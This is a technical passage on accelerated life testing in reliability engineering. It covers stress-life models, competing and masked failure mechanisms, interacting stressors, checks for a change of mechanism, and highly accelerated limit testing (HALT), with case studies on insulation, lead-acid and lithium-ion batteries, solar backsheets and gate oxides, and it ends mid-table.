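The relevant variable is usually voltage stress, the voltage per millimeter of thickness. Escobar and Meeker discuss a test of mica-based insulation for the conducting bars in generators, where the organic binder slowly degrades until the insulation can no longer withstand the voltage. The insulation was designed for 120 volts per millimeter (V/mm). Engineers tested 15 samples at each of five levels from 170 to 220 V/mm for 6,480 hours, or about nine months.

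The fitted exponent was 9, which gives an acceleration factor of 23 at 170 V/mm. The factor would be 11 with an exponent of 7, and 46 with an exponent of 11. All 15 samples at 170 V/mm survived the nine months, which would be equivalent to 17 years at the design voltage if the exponent is 9, 8.5 years if it is 7, and 34 years if it is 11. The increase from 120 to 170 V/mm is proportionally the same as the increase from 60 to 85 percent humidity in the corrosion example, where an exponent of 2.7 gave a factor of only 2.6.

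Large exponents are hard to estimate accurately. The median life was about 4,900 hours at 210 V/mm and 3,000 hours at 220 V/mm. Those two medians alone give an exponent of 10.4 and an acceleration factor of about 340 between 210 V/mm and the design voltage. If the median at 210 V/mm had been 4,500 hours, which is well within the scatter of 15 samples, the exponent would have been 8.6 and the factor about 120. Using all five levels makes the estimate steadier, but every failure still happened at 190 V/mm or above.

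Escobar and Meeker offer a simple physical picture that leads to the inverse power law. Suppose the insulation can withstand a voltage S that declines with age t:

S = S₀ × t^(−1/p)

The insulation fails when S falls to the applied voltage V. Solving for the age at that moment gives t = (S₀/V)^p, the inverse power law. With p = 9, the insulation loses about 7 percent of its remaining strength each time its age doubles. A sample at 120 V/mm can lose more strength before it fails than one at 170 V/mm, and at that rate of decline the extra loss takes a long time. This derivation makes the formula plausible, but it assumes that strength declines as a power law without explaining why. Escobar and Meeker acknowledge that the formula is not based on an understanding of what happens to the molecules, and that engineers use it because it has often described their data well.

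A molecular theory does not guarantee a reliable extrapolation either. Around 2000, two physical theories competed to explain gate-oxide breakdown. In the bond-breaking theory that Blish and Durrant favor, life is proportional to exp(−γE), where E is the electric field. In the other, electrons passing through the oxide cause the damage, and life is proportional to exp(G/E). For a test at 8 megavolts per centimeter and use at 4, typical constants from Blish and Durrant give an acceleration factor of about 160,000 with the first theory and 10^19 with the second. Long tests at low fields favored the first theory, but Blish and Durrant considered it reliable only for oxides thicker than about 4 nanometers.

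### Combining stressors: the generalized Eyring model

Tests often raise two stressors at once, which can save time without pushing either to an extreme. The generalized Eyring model extends the formula for temperature to cover a second stressor:

R = γ T^m exp(−Ea/kT) × exp(BX + CX/kT)

R is again the rate of the process that leads to failure. X is a function of the other stressor, usually its logarithm, and B and C are constants for the process. Engineers normally drop T^m. If C is zero, the acceleration factor is the factor for temperature multiplied by the factor for the other stressor. Peck's model is this case with X as the logarithm of humidity. The formula becomes Black's equation, which engineers use for electromigration, when X is the logarithm of current density.

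Multiplying acceleration factors can produce very large numbers. Blish and Durrant compare a test at 130 °C, 85 percent humidity and 6 volts with a chip in an office computer at 50 °C, 10 percent humidity and 5 volts. Humidity contributes a factor of 323, temperature 210 and voltage 1.2, for a total of about 81,000. A hundred hours of testing would then represent more than 900 years of office use. R. A. Evans wrote in 1991 that acceleration factors of 10 are not unreasonable, but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination". This is too strict as a general rule, since Hallberg and Peck's formula fitted measured lives from about a thousandth of the life in the standard test to a thousand times that life. But it is a fair warning about the office example, because the humidity factor, the largest of the three, depends on a humidity far below any in Peck's original epoxy data.

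Multiplying the effects of two stressors is valid only if each has the same proportional effect at every level of the other. The constant C allows for an interaction, where one stressor's effect depends on the level of the other. If X is the logarithm of voltage, the rate is proportional to V^(B + C/kT), so the voltage exponent changes with temperature.

Suppose that raising the voltage on some insulation from 120 to 170 V/mm makes it fail 23 times as fast when cool, and that heating it at 120 V/mm makes it fail 20 times as fast. If heat also lowers the voltage exponent from 9 to 7, the higher voltage makes the hot insulation fail only about 11 times as fast, and the two stresses together make it fail about 230 times as fast. An engineer who assumed no interaction would multiply 23 by 20, get 460, and predict twice the true life.

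To detect an interaction, engineers have to test combinations of the two stressors. Blish and Durrant suggest starting with a grid of two or three levels of each. Hallberg and Peck plotted their humidity results at different temperatures and saw no strong interaction, which supports multiplying the temperature and humidity factors in Peck's formula.

An interaction can also result from how engineers measure a stressor. Suppose the logarithm of an insulator's life depends on its thickness and on the volts per millimeter across it, with no interaction between the two. An extra 100 volts then has twice as much effect on a 1-millimeter layer as on a 2-millimeter layer. Engineers who recorded total voltage would therefore need an interaction term between voltage and thickness, which they wouldn't need if they recorded volts per millimeter.

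Adding an interaction term can also ruin the prediction for normal use, as it did for the light-emitting diodes. Escobar and Meeker say that simple models with the right shape have generally proved more useful than elaborate ones with many constants.

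## Why the stress must speed up the same mechanism and add no other

Peck's formula describes corrosion, the Coffin-Manson formula describes cracking, and the inverse power law describes the breakdown of insulation. Most products can fail in several such ways, and raising a stressor rarely speeds them all up by the same factor. Escobar and Meeker therefore begin their guidelines for accelerated tests by requiring that the test produce the same failure mode that occurs in the field.

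The stress must speed up the mechanism that makes the product fail in normal use, without adding another. Matching the failure mode is not enough, because different mechanisms, such as a growing filament and a loose screw, can cause the same short circuit.

### Two mechanisms, two acceleration factors

Suppose a product can fail through either of two independent mechanisms, A and B. In use, A alone would end its life at age T_A and B alone at age T_B. The product fails at whichever age comes first:

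T(use) = min(T_A, T_B)

The test shortens the two times by different factors:

T(test) = min(T_A / AF_A, T_B / AF_B)

If the factors are equal, the second line is the first divided by AF, and an engineer can convert every lifetime with one number. If they differ, the right number depends on which mechanism makes each unit fail. It is AF_A for a unit that would fail through A both in the test and in use, and AF_B for one that would fail through B both times. For a unit that fails through A in the test but would fail through B in use, it is between AF_A and AF_B.

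Consider a device that runs at 40 °C in use and at 125 °C in the test. The Arrhenius formula gives these lives:

| Mechanism | Activation energy | Life at 125 °C | Acceleration factor | Life at 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 eV | 1,000 hours | 2,730 | 311 years |
| B | 0.3 eV | 10,000 hours | 10.7 | 12 years |

In the test, the devices fail through A at about 1,000 hours. An engineer could examine them, correctly identify A, apply the correct activation energy and predict a life of 311 years, but the devices would last about 12 years in use. That is about 107 times their life in the test, a ratio that matches neither mechanism's acceleration factor.

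The two mechanisms take equally long to cause failure at about 85 °C, and A comes first only at higher temperatures. A test below 85 °C would reveal B, but it would take more than three years.

A single hot test may not rank products correctly. Suppose a rival device resists mechanism A twice as well but mechanism B only half as well. It lasts 2,000 hours in the test, compared with 1,000 for the original device, but only about 6 years in use, compared with 12. NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, advises that a test at one stress level can rank products only if engineers know the acceleration factors of all the relevant mechanisms, or know that those factors are equal.

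Two processes can also cause trouble by adding to the same damage. Escobar and Meeker describe a product that degrades through two chemical reactions at once:

D(t) = D₁[1 − exp(−R₁t)] + D₂[1 − exp(−R₂t)]

Each reaction has its own rate, R, and its own limit, D₁ or D₂. Suppose a glued joint can lose up to 40 percent of its strength through one reaction and up to 60 percent through the other. Both reactions run at the same rate in use, at 40 °C, but a test at 125 °C speeds up the first 2,730-fold and the second 10.7-fold. In the test, the joint loses 30 percent of its strength about 720 times as fast as in use, because the faster reaction can do nearly all of that damage. It loses 50 percent only 41 times as fast, because the last 10 percent has to come from the slower reaction. The acceleration factor therefore depends on how much damage the engineer counts as failure.

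### New mechanisms at high stress

High stress can start a process that plays no part in normal use. Kalkanis and Rosso (1989) wanted to estimate the life of a mylar-polyurethane insulation for high-performance electromagnets at its design voltage, which Escobar and Meeker take to be 50 kilovolts per millimeter (kV/mm). They tested 46 specimens at five voltage stresses, from 100.3 to 361.4 kV/mm, and recorded how long each took to break down (the *mylarpoly* data set).

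At the four lower levels, a plot of life against voltage on logarithmic scales is roughly a straight line, as the inverse power law requires. The results at the highest level, 361.4 kV/mm, depart from that line. Insulation engineers suggested to Escobar and Meeker that heat had built up in the specimens at that voltage, an effect that did not matter at the lower levels. Escobar and Meeker left the highest level out of their analysis.

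Meeker (2016), in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, warns that an analyst who does not recognize a new failure mode at high stress will be too optimistic. Early failures at the highest stress make the fitted line steeper, so it predicts a longer life at low stress. Suppose an insulation lasts 2,560 minutes at 100 kV/mm and 160 minutes at 200, which implies an exponent of 4. It should last 10 minutes at 400 kV/mm, but heat destroys it in one. A straight line fitted to all three results has an exponent of about 5.7 and predicts a life of about 190,000 minutes at 50 kV/mm, where the true life is about 41,000.

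If an engineer already knows the exponent and tests only at the highest level, the forecast is too short instead. With an exponent of 4, the one-minute life at 400 kV/mm converts to about 4,100 minutes at 50 kV/mm, a tenth of the true life. So the same early failures can make a forecast nearly five times too long or ten times too short, depending on how the engineer uses them.

The light-emitting diodes (LEDs) mentioned earlier had a similar problem. Engineers tested 50 LEDs at each of six combinations of temperature and current. They counted an LED as failed when its light fell to 60 percent of the initial level. None dimmed that far during the test, so the analysts extended each LED's dimming curve to estimate when it would. At the harshest combination, 130 °C and 40 milliamperes (mA), a new failure mode appeared. The engineers at first included these results, and their estimates of life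 in normal use, at 20 °C and 20 mA, were physically impossible. This alerted them to the problem, but they might have accepted a forecast that was five times too long.

The risk grows as test conditions move further from those of normal use. Pecht considers chip failure mechanisms only between −55 and 125 °C, and warns that how they depend on stress can change considerably far outside that range.

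### Masked failures

A masked failure would come first in use but does not appear in the test, because the test speeds up another mechanism more. It always makes the forecast too long, because the product fails before the mechanism seen in the test would end its life. Mechanism B in the example above causes a masked failure.

Telephone companies use sealed lead-acid batteries for backup power. *Accelerated Life Testing*, by Vaccaro, Landwehrle and Evans, describes how the industry tested these batteries in hot chambers and assumed that their life halves for every 9 °C rise. By that rule, a battery ages about 15 times as fast at 60 °C as at 25 °C. In the hot tests, the positive plates corroded and grew until the battery failed, so manufacturers calculated battery life from plate growth. But the batteries did not last as long as advertised, and few of them failed through plate growth. In batteries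 from many manufacturers, the lead strap on the negative plates fractured.

Heat hid this failure by protecting the strap. Charging keeps the negative plates at a voltage slightly beyond the one they would settle at on their own. At room temperature the difference can be too small to keep the strap from corroding, but it grows as the battery warms. Vaccaro and colleagues plotted life against temperature for both mechanisms and found that the strap fails first below about 50 °C and the positive plates fail first above it. When one of the laboratories ran batteries at room temperature, it readily found fractured straps, which it had rarely seen in hot tests. Wrapping the strap in glass-mat separator brought an immediate improvement.

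Vaccaro and colleagues say that manufacturers were developing batteries mainly to pass the hot accelerated tests and tended to disregard their performance at room temperature. This is the same danger as with the rival device above, which does better in the test and worse in use.

The same tests were too pessimistic about other failures. At 60 °C the plastic battery cases softened and bulged, so the plates inside were no longer pressed together properly. Most of the 14 battery models in one test program failed this way, but the problem never appeared at room temperature. Extrapolating from tests at 50, 60 and 70 °C also overestimated the rate of water loss at 25 °C by a factor of about six. None of the 70 batteries that a laboratory ran to failure at room temperature came close to failing from water loss.

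An accelerated test masks a failure mechanism most completely when the stress slows that mechanism down, as heat slows hot-carrier damage in many older chips. Testing such chips at high temperature for months could reveal almost nothing about this damage.

### Stressors that interact

A test can also miss a failure because it never applies the necessary stresses together. Solar panels have a plastic backsheet that insulates the electrical parts. A polyamide backsheet called AAA became popular during the 2010s because it was cheaper and easier to recycle than older types. Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues (2021), in *Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing through failure analysis of polyamide-based photovoltaic backsheets*, report that some cracked after only four years outdoors and that more than 90 percent failed within seven. By then, about 12 gigawatts of panels had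 AAA backsheets. The cracks can expose people to electric shock, and owners often had to replace whole panels.

The standard tests for solar panels had not produced these cracks. *Correlation of Advanced Accelerated Stress Testing with Polyamide-Based Photovoltaic Backsheet Field-Failures* attributes this to the tests lacking the necessary combination or sequence of stresses. This explanation does not require a faster mechanism to have interfered, as one did in the batteries.

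Owen-Bellini and colleagues conclude that the backsheet fails in several steps. Ultraviolet light oxidizes the surface and makes it brittle, so tiny cracks open. Heat and humidity make the polypropylene in the middle layer more crystalline, which probably makes that layer easier to crack. When the panel cools, the plastic shrinks and stiffens, and the resulting tension drives the cracks through the whole sheet.

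To reproduce this, they exposed small panels to a repeating cycle of UV light, humidity, mechanical load and temperatures from −20 to 90 °C. After 184 days, one panel had cracked right through. They also tested the stresses separately, keeping one sample at 90 °C in the dark for 2,000 hours and another under UV light at 45 °C for 1,500 hours. Both showed little or no degradation, although the first spent more time at 90 °C than the cracked panel and the second received about four times as much UV light. Oxidation by UV light seems to need heat to proceed quickly.

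The experiment used only one or two samples per treatment, and it did not reproduce everything seen outdoors. The cracks in the laboratory panel ran over the metal ribbons that connect the solar cells. In panels from Rome and Bergamo, they ran between the cells, where acetic acid from the panel's encapsulant may have contributed. NIST found more breakdown products in polyamide strips exposed to this acid, which supports that explanation. Still, comparison with the separate heat and UV tests gives strong evidence that heat and UV do much more damage together.

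Ignoring an interaction between stresses can make the predicted life too long or too short. Separate tests made the backsheets look too durable because the failure never appeared. Engineers could instead have tested panels under combined stress, then converted the result by multiplying the acceleration factors measured separately for heat and UV light. If the two stresses reinforce each other, that product is too small and the predicted life is too short. The predicted life is too long when heat weakens the effect of voltage, as in the insulation example in the previous section, because the product of the factors is then too large.

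Raising one stressor can also change another inside the product. Battery test standards keep the charging voltage fixed, but heat changes that voltage's effect on each plate. At 25 °C it holds the positive plate about 120 millivolts above its resting voltage, but at 60 °C only about 78. Vaccaro and colleagues found that at 60 °C plates grow about twice as fast at 120 millivolts as at 78. A standard hot test therefore overstates life about twofold even for plate growth, the mechanism it does reveal.

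Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list failing to understand interactions among the pitfalls of accelerated testing. But adding an interaction term to the formula can make its predictions worse. In the LED analysis, the formula with this term predicted shorter lives under gentler conditions. The term makes the exponent for current change with temperature, as a straight-line function of 1/T. Suppose the fitted exponent is 4 at 130 °C and 2 at 77 °C. At 20 °C it is then about −1, and the formula predicts that halving the current would halve the life.

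The new failure mode at 130 °C and 40 mA probably contributed to this result. Extra failures at the highest temperature and current affect the fit as an interaction would, because they make the combination look worse than expected from the separate effects of temperature and current. In his corrected analysis, Meeker removed the results from that combination and the interaction term. The predicted lives then rose as temperature and current fell, as they should.

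### Modeling several mechanisms together

The rule still matters even though engineers can often model several mechanisms together. If they know that a device can fail through mechanism A or B, they can estimate a life distribution and an acceleration factor for each. JMP, a maker of statistical software, says this is not much harder than analyzing one failure mode, provided that engineers know which mode caused each failure and that the modes are statistically independent.

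The method treats failures from other mechanisms as censored. To study A, the analyst counts a unit that failed through B at 800 hours as showing only that A would have taken longer than 800 hours. The analyst then does the same for B. If S_A(t) is the fraction of units that would survive A to age t in the test, and S_B(t) the same for B, the fraction surviving both in use is

S(use, t) = S_A(t / AF_A) × S_B(t / AF_B)

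Each mechanism now has its own acceleration factor, so the forecast no longer depends on finding one factor for the whole device.

Meeker uses field data on 30 units of a product called Device-G to show why recording the cause of each failure is worthwhile. Electrical surges caused 15 failures, wear caused 7, and 8 units were still working when the study ended at 300,000 cycles. A single Weibull curve fitted to all the failures implies a failure rate that falls slightly with age. But wear normally makes failures more frequent as a product ages, and the single curve hides this increase. Fitting a separate curve to each cause avoids this problem and also lets engineers estimate how much they would gain by protecting the device against surges.

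The calculation still depends on the test producing some failures of each kind. In the example with A and B, suppose the lifetimes for each mechanism vary as much as Device-A's did. About one unit in 20 would fail through B during the test, so 200 units would give about ten such failures, enough for a rough estimate. If the lifetimes varied half as much, only about one unit in 2,200 would fail through B, and the engineers would very probably see only failures through A.

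If all units fail through A at around 1,000 hours, the test shows only that B usually takes longer than that. B's acceleration factor is 10.7, so 1,000 hours of testing correspond to about 1.2 years at 40 °C. An engineer who knew about B could therefore claim only that lifetime from this test, rather than 311 years. To support a longer claim, the engineer would need a separate test that raises a stressor to which B is more sensitive, such as voltage, and an engineer who did not know about B would have no reason to run it.

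When nothing fails, the test does not even identify A. Meeker recounts that General Electric stopped accelerated tests of a new refrigerator compressor after a year without failures and had more than a million in service by 1987. The first failed after a year and a half, and nearly all of them would have failed early. Replacing them cost more than $450 million.

The assumption of independence can also be wrong. Cracks in a solar backsheet let in moisture, which speeds up corrosion inside the panel. Panels that crack early are therefore likely to corrode early, and an analyst who treats cracked panels as censored for corrosion will overestimate how long panels take to corrode. Engineers cannot detect this dependence from failure times alone if they remove each unit at its first failure, because they never see when the other mechanism would have caused it to fail. They have to judge from what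 they know about the mechanisms whether one affects another.

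## How engineers check that the mechanism has not changed

Engineers can check whether a stress has changed what makes a product fail by opening the failed units, comparing the spread of lifetimes at different stress levels, and seeing whether lifetime follows the expected line as the stress changes. They can also stay below stresses at which they know the material changes. Each of these methods can miss problems that another would catch.

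### Opening the failed units

The most direct check is failure analysis. Engineers cut open units that failed in the test and units that customers returned, and look for the same damage in both. Small differences in the damage can matter. The solar backsheets in the previous section cracked right through both in the laboratory and outdoors, but in different places, which suggested that acid inside the panel contributed to the cracking outdoors.

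Engineers can examine only failures that have already happened, so failure analysis of test units cannot reveal a masked failure. A new product also has no returned units for comparison. Meeker gives the example of the Bell Cell, a radically new lead-acid battery that AT&T introduced in 1972. An accelerated test had predicted a life of 70 years, and hundreds of thousands of the batteries went into service during the 1970s. Problems began in 1978, and the owners had to replace a large proportion of the batteries.

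### The spread of lifetimes

A stress that only rescales time divides every lifetime by the same factor, so

ln T(test) = ln T(use) − ln AF

If higher stress only speeds up the same mechanism, the logarithms of the failure times all shift by the same amount and their spread stays the same. If the spread differs between stress levels, another mechanism may have taken over. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* describes a likelihood-ratio test for this. The engineer fits the data once with a separate spread for each stress level and once with a common spread, then checks whether the separate spreads improve the fit by more than chance would explain.

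The check is weak when few units fail. Suppose ten units fail at each of two temperatures, and the logarithms of their lifetimes follow a normal distribution. One spread would have to be about 2.7 times the other for a standard test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Two different mechanisms may also happen to have similar spreads.

The spread can also change when the mechanism has not. Metal fatigue lives vary less at high stress, even though cracks cause failure at every stress level. Escobar and Meeker describe superalloy fatigue data in which the evidence for a changing spread was not strong, but they still preferred a model that allowed for it because the pattern is typical of fatigue.

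Engineers can also look for signs of a second failure mode in the lifetimes at a single stress level. They use a Weibull probability plot, with axes scaled so that lifetimes from one Weibull distribution fall on a straight line. According to Meeker, a change of slope often indicates a second failure mode. Meeker found an example in field data on 2,256 jet-engine bleed systems, which draw compressed air from the engine, and then fitted separate lines to the systems at one base and to those everywhere else. But plots of small samples often bend by chance. Meeker shows how much by plotting simulated samples of 10, 20 and 40 values, all from the same distribution.

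### A straight line on an Arrhenius plot

If life follows the Arrhenius formula, then

ln(life) = constant + (Ea/k) × (1/T)

A plot of log life against 1/T is therefore a straight line, and its slope gives the activation energy. Battery researchers often plot the logarithm of the aging rate instead, which reverses the sign of the slope. Ayari, Wan and colleagues (2026) say in *Time and Temperature Dependent Aging Mechanisms in Commercial Lithium-Ion Cells* that points on one straight line can be taken to come from the same main mechanism.

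Lithium-ion cells are a clear example of a bend. For *Temperature dependent ageing mechanisms in Lithium-ion batteries* (2014), Waldmann and colleagues repeatedly charged and discharged commercial cells at temperatures from −20 to 70 °C until they held less than 80 percent of their initial capacity. The cells aged faster as the temperature moved away from 25 °C in either direction. The researchers then took the cells apart and examined them with electron microscopes and X-rays. In the cold, the main cause of aging was lithium plating, in which metallic lithium collects on the negative electrode instead of entering it. In the warmer cells, the positive electrode had degenerated and a film had grown over the negative one.

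Ayari and colleagues cite an activation energy of 0.38 eV between 25 and 70 °C for a cell with similar chemistry. An engineer who tested only in that range would see a straight line. Extending that line would suggest that the cell lasts nearly four times as long at 0 °C as at 25 °C, but it would actually wear out sooner at 0 °C.

The bend in the Arrhenius plot can occur at temperatures other than 25 °C. Kucinskis, Bozorgchenani and colleagues (2022), in *Arrhenius plots for Li-ion battery ageing as a function of temperature*, found that its position depends on the charging rate, the electrodes and how worn the cell already is. Ayari and colleagues studied the effect of wear in 33 commercial cells with a little silicon in the negative electrode. At the slower of two charging rates, the cells aged most slowly at 15 °C when new and at 30 °C once they had lost about a tenth of their capacity.

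This shift changes the acceleration factor during the test. The slopes that Ayari and colleagues fitted imply that a new cell ages about 2.7 times as fast at 45 °C as at 25 °C, but that a partly worn cell ages at roughly the same rate at both temperatures. A hot test would therefore speed up early wear but barely affect later wear. At the faster charging rate, the worn cells had no minimum up to 45 °C.

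The likely reason is that cycling damages the silicon compound, which leaves less room for lithium in the negative electrode and makes plating more likely. Ayari and colleagues cite earlier work by Flügel and colleagues, who found that cycling the same type of cell at 45 °C made it more prone to plating when it later ran at 0 °C. Engineers would not see this effect if they ran separate hot and cold tests on new cells.

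A bend can also appear without a change of mechanism. *Lithium-ion battery degradation* (2023), a modeling study, explains that cold slows the reaction that forms the film on the negative electrode, but also slows lithium's movement inside that electrode, which makes the film grow faster. So film growth alone may not follow a straight line. Waldmann and colleagues could be more confident that a change of mechanism caused their bend because they had opened the cells.

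A straight line within the tested range does not rule out a bend outside it. Results at two temperatures always fit a straight line, so engineers need at least three to check whether the line is straight, and even three may not be enough. The device with two mechanisms in the previous section would give an almost straight line at 105, 125 and 145 °C, because the mechanism that limits its life in use causes failure first only below about 85 °C.

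### Staying below known thresholds

Engineers can avoid some changes of mechanism by keeping the stress below the point where a material melts, softens or decomposes. Peck's humidity tests, for example, had to stay below the temperature at which the epoxy softens.

In metals, the limit on test temperature can be far below the melting point. The textbook chapter *Time-to-Failure Models for Selected Failure Mechanisms in Integrated Circuits* explains that atoms generally move along the boundaries between crystal grains at temperatures below half the melting point in kelvin. Above that, they can move mainly through the grains themselves, with roughly twice the activation energy. For pure aluminum, the change would come at about 190 °C. If the activation energies were 0.6 and 1.2 eV, an engineer who extrapolated from 190 to 55 °C with the higher value would overstate life about 500-fold.

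A threshold may depend on several stressors at once. Ayari and colleagues cite experiments at 12 °C in which lithium plating was absent when a full charge took about five hours, slight at two hours and heavy at one hour. At 50 °C, plating began only when charging took half an hour or less. A temperature limit alone therefore cannot prevent plating. *"Knees" in lithium-ion battery aging trajectories* (2022), a review, adds that high pressure on a cell can also cause plating, and that researchers have no consistent numerical definition of a "high" charging rate or a "low" temperature.

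Engineers can stay below a threshold only if they know about it. In the mylar-polyurethane test, analysts could tell that 361 kV/mm was too high because the specimens tested at that level failed too early to fit the line.

### Why test data cannot settle the question

Statistical checks depend on observed failures, but few units fail near use conditions. Escobar and Meeker warn that test data generally have very little power to detect any but the most serious errors in a formula.

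The spring test from the first section shows how much can depend on one assumption. Meeker, Escobar and Zayac tested springs under twelve sets of conditions, which differed in compression distance, processing temperature and processing method. Every spring failed under five of these, and none failed within 5 million cycles under one. To relate life to the compression distance x, the analysts replaced x with

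W = (x^λ − 1)/λ

When λ is 1, W is the distance minus a constant. As λ approaches 0, W approaches the logarithm of x. The analysts could therefore try a range of formulas by varying λ. Changing λ from 0 to 1 cut the estimated life from 900 million cycles to 84 million, moving it from above the target of 500 million to below it.

The data could not rule out the lower estimate, so a cautious designer could have assumed λ = 1. Escobar and Meeker say that the springs would miss the target even with the logarithm, presumably because the confidence interval around 900 million extends below 500 million. Varying an assumption like this, which is called sensitivity analysis, shows how much the forecast depends on the assumption, but not which version is right.

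### Rival formulas for oxide breakdown

Even when engineers know what ends a product's life, they may not know which formula to use. Gate-oxide breakdown, with its two competing theories, is an example. Li, Shekhar and colleagues (2024), in *A Review on Gate Oxide Failure Mechanisms of Silicon Carbide Semiconductor Devices*, call the choice between the two main formulas unresolved:

ln(life) = a − γE  or  ln(life) = b + G/E

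E is again the electric field, and the other letters are constants at a given temperature. The first formula comes from the bond-breaking theory, and the second comes from the theory that current through the oxide causes the failure.

Li and colleagues describe evidence against each formula. The first does not explain why breakdown changes when engineers reverse the positive and negative electrodes. The theory behind the second attributes breakdown to energetic holes, but in one experiment, injecting such holes beforehand did not affect breakdown.

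Suppose engineers test oxides at fields from 7.55 to 8.21 megavolts per centimeter (MV/cm), where one data set in the review gives γ = 5.4. With G = 336, the two formulas predict lifetimes within about 8 percent of each other across this range. If individual lifetimes typically differ from the median by a factor of about 1.6, engineers would need to test more than 500 oxides at each of three fields for an 80 percent chance of telling the formulas apart.

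The choice of formula matters a great deal at lower fields. If the median life in the middle of the test range is 10 hours, the first formula gives a median life of about 3.5 years at 6.4 MV/cm, and the second gives about 22 years. At 4 MV/cm, the predictions differ by a factor of about 700 million.

Some of the trouble comes from the mechanism changing within the range of the tests. In three data sets that Li and colleagues compare, γ is about 9 to 10 at high fields but only 3.6 to 5.4 at lower ones, so extrapolating from high-field data alone greatly overestimates life. The total charge that passes through an oxide before it breaks down stays near 10 coulombs per square centimeter up to about 9 MV/cm, then drops sharply. Engineers can measure this charge to check for a change of mechanism without relying on a lifetime formula.

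According to the trade magazine Compound Semiconductor, most silicon carbide researchers use the first formula, which gives the most conservative estimates, while the second gives extremely optimistic ones. Using the first formula is sensible for safety, but that does not show that it is correct.

Longer tests at lower fields provide better evidence. *Identification of the (root E+1/E)-dependence* uses low-field tests that ran for more than a year to compare lifetime formulas for the porous insulation between a chip's wires. Fitting the most successful formula at high fields gave values of 32 and 14.5 for its two constants. Separate electrical measurements gave 31 and 14. This agreement is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the second pair of values did not come from lifetimes.

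Sometimes the choice of formula hardly matters. *Low field TDDB of BEOL interconnects using >40 months of data* found that a simple power law and a more detailed physical model fitted the data equally well and made very similar predictions for lower fields. However, one of the materials had different acceleration factors at high and low fields, so testing it only at high fields could have led to wrong predictions for low fields.

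### How much acceleration engineers can justify

R. A. Evans warned about acceleration factors much above 10 and complained that they involve "lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". Large factors are more sensitive to errors in the model's parameters. Overestimating the activation energy in the Arrhenius formula, or the exponent in a power law, by 10 percent raises the acceleration factor to the power 1.1, so a factor of 10 becomes 12.6 and a factor of 1,000 becomes about 2,000. To reach a large factor, engineers also have to test further from use conditions, which makes a new mechanism more likely.

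Quanterion's *Using Accelerated Life Testing to Assess Warranty Risk* gives an example that fits Evans's description. The acceleration factor is 11,363, which would make 100 hours of testing equivalent to about 130 years of use. No units had failed, and the calculation used default values for the activation energy (1 eV) and the humidity exponent (2.7). Quanterion cautions that these constants can greatly affect the result.

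A strict limit of 10 on the acceleration factor would rule out much established practice. Satellite builders who have eight months to test parts that must last 10 to 15 years need a factor of 15 to 22, and chip makers routinely use a factor of 77. The size of the factor matters less than how well engineers know the mechanism and its constants. If they know the activation energy to within 2 percent, a factor of 1,000 is uncertain by only about 15 percent.

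Escobar and Meeker accept that extensive experience with a particular stressor and failure mechanism may justify extrapolation when theory is lacking. That experience is most convincing when it comes from similar materials and a similar range of stress, and when earlier products lasted about as long in service as their tests predicted. The theory behind a formula may come later. According to *Time-to-Failure Models for Selected Failure Mechanisms in Integrated Circuits*, the first of the two oxide formulas was purely empirical when researchers introduced it.

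Experience with one material may not apply to another. The same chapter gives an exponent of 2 for the effect of current density on electromigration in aluminum alloys without barrier layers, and 1 for copper. A manufacturer that switched to copper and kept the old exponent would calculate an acceleration factor of 100 for a tenfold increase in current density, instead of the correct 10. AT&T had little relevant experience for the Bell Cell because the design was so new. Even a widely used rule may not have proved reliable, such as the battery industry's rule that life halves for every 9 °C rise.

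### Six conditions for predicting life

A quantitative accelerated test, meaning an overstress test intended to estimate life at use conditions, should meet six conditions:

1. Engineers define failure by a measurable limit, such as 80 percent of a battery's initial capacity, and the test units are comparable to the ones customers will use.
2. Engineers have identified the mechanism that causes failure in the test, and have evidence that it also operates in use.
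3. The stressor drives that mechanism, and engineers can measure it on a single scale that includes both the test level and the use level.
4. No new mechanism appears anywhere in the tested range.
5. Physical theory or relevant experience justifies the formula that relates life to stress. If several formulas remain plausible, engineers report how far their predictions differ.
6. Units that fail in the field show the same damage as the test units, at about the ages the test predicted. For a new product, engineers can check this only after it has been in service for some time.

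## Highly accelerated life testing finds weaknesses and does not predict life

A test that fails most of these conditions can still be useful, as long as nobody uses it to predict life. In highly accelerated life testing, or HALT, engineers stress a few prototypes far beyond what the product will meet in service, until something breaks. They find out why it broke, strengthen it, and raise the stress again to find the next weak point.

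Hobbs (2008), in *HALT and HASS The Accepted Quality and Reliability Paradigm*, writes that he coined the name HALT in 1988, after 18 years of calling the method "design ruggedization". He writes that engineers running a HALT want failures, because each one gives them something to improve, whereas in qualification testing they hope to see none and tend to dismiss any that occur as the result of overstress.

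The word "life" in the name is misleading, because the test measures how much stress a design can take, not how long it lasts. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Product Accelerated Testing* (2023), which reproduces the international standard IEC 62506 of 2013, expands the acronym HALT as "highly accelerated limit test" and calls the older wording an error. The newer edition, IEC's *Methods for product accelerated testing* (2023), also uses "limit". Researchers who study capacitor materials use the same acronym for a test that does estimate life. They hold a component under extreme stress until its insulation breaks down, then extrapolate to normal conditions with an Eyring-type formula, as *Electrical Degradation in Dielectric and Piezoelectric Oxides* (2024) describes.

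### How engineers run a HALT

Engineers first choose the stress at which they will stop if nothing has failed. They mount the product in a chamber that can heat, cool and shake it, connect instruments to monitor whether it still works, and check that everything functions. Sometimes they remove the casing so the air reaches the parts inside.

Engineers usually begin with cold, lowering the temperature in steps and letting the product settle before testing it at each one. When it stops working, they warm it up again. If it recovers, perhaps after a reset, the temperature at which it stopped is its operating limit. They then go colder until they reach the temperature from which it no longer recovers, which is its destruct limit. A cracked solder joint may conduct again once the stress is gone, so they also shake the product gently while testing it to expose such damage.

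They do the same with heat, then switch rapidly between the hot and cold operating limits, then apply vibration, and finally combine vibration with the temperature cycles. Whenever a part fails, they repair it, reinforce it, or protect it from the stress, for instance by blowing cool air on it or moving it outside the chamber. They can then test the rest of the product at higher stress, which can reveal failures they would miss if they stopped at the first one.

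Afterwards the engineers trace each failure to its root cause, decide which ones could occur in service, change the design and test it again. The whole test typically takes about three days. The standard recommends testing 7 to 10 units, but says engineers often test only one.

One of the standard's examples is a converter that supplies steady voltages to electronics in an aeroplane. Vibration levels are root-mean-square averages, in multiples of gravitational acceleration (g).

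| Stress | What happened | Cause or response |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Unstable start-up at −70 °C; operating limit −76 °C | No change: limit of the technology |
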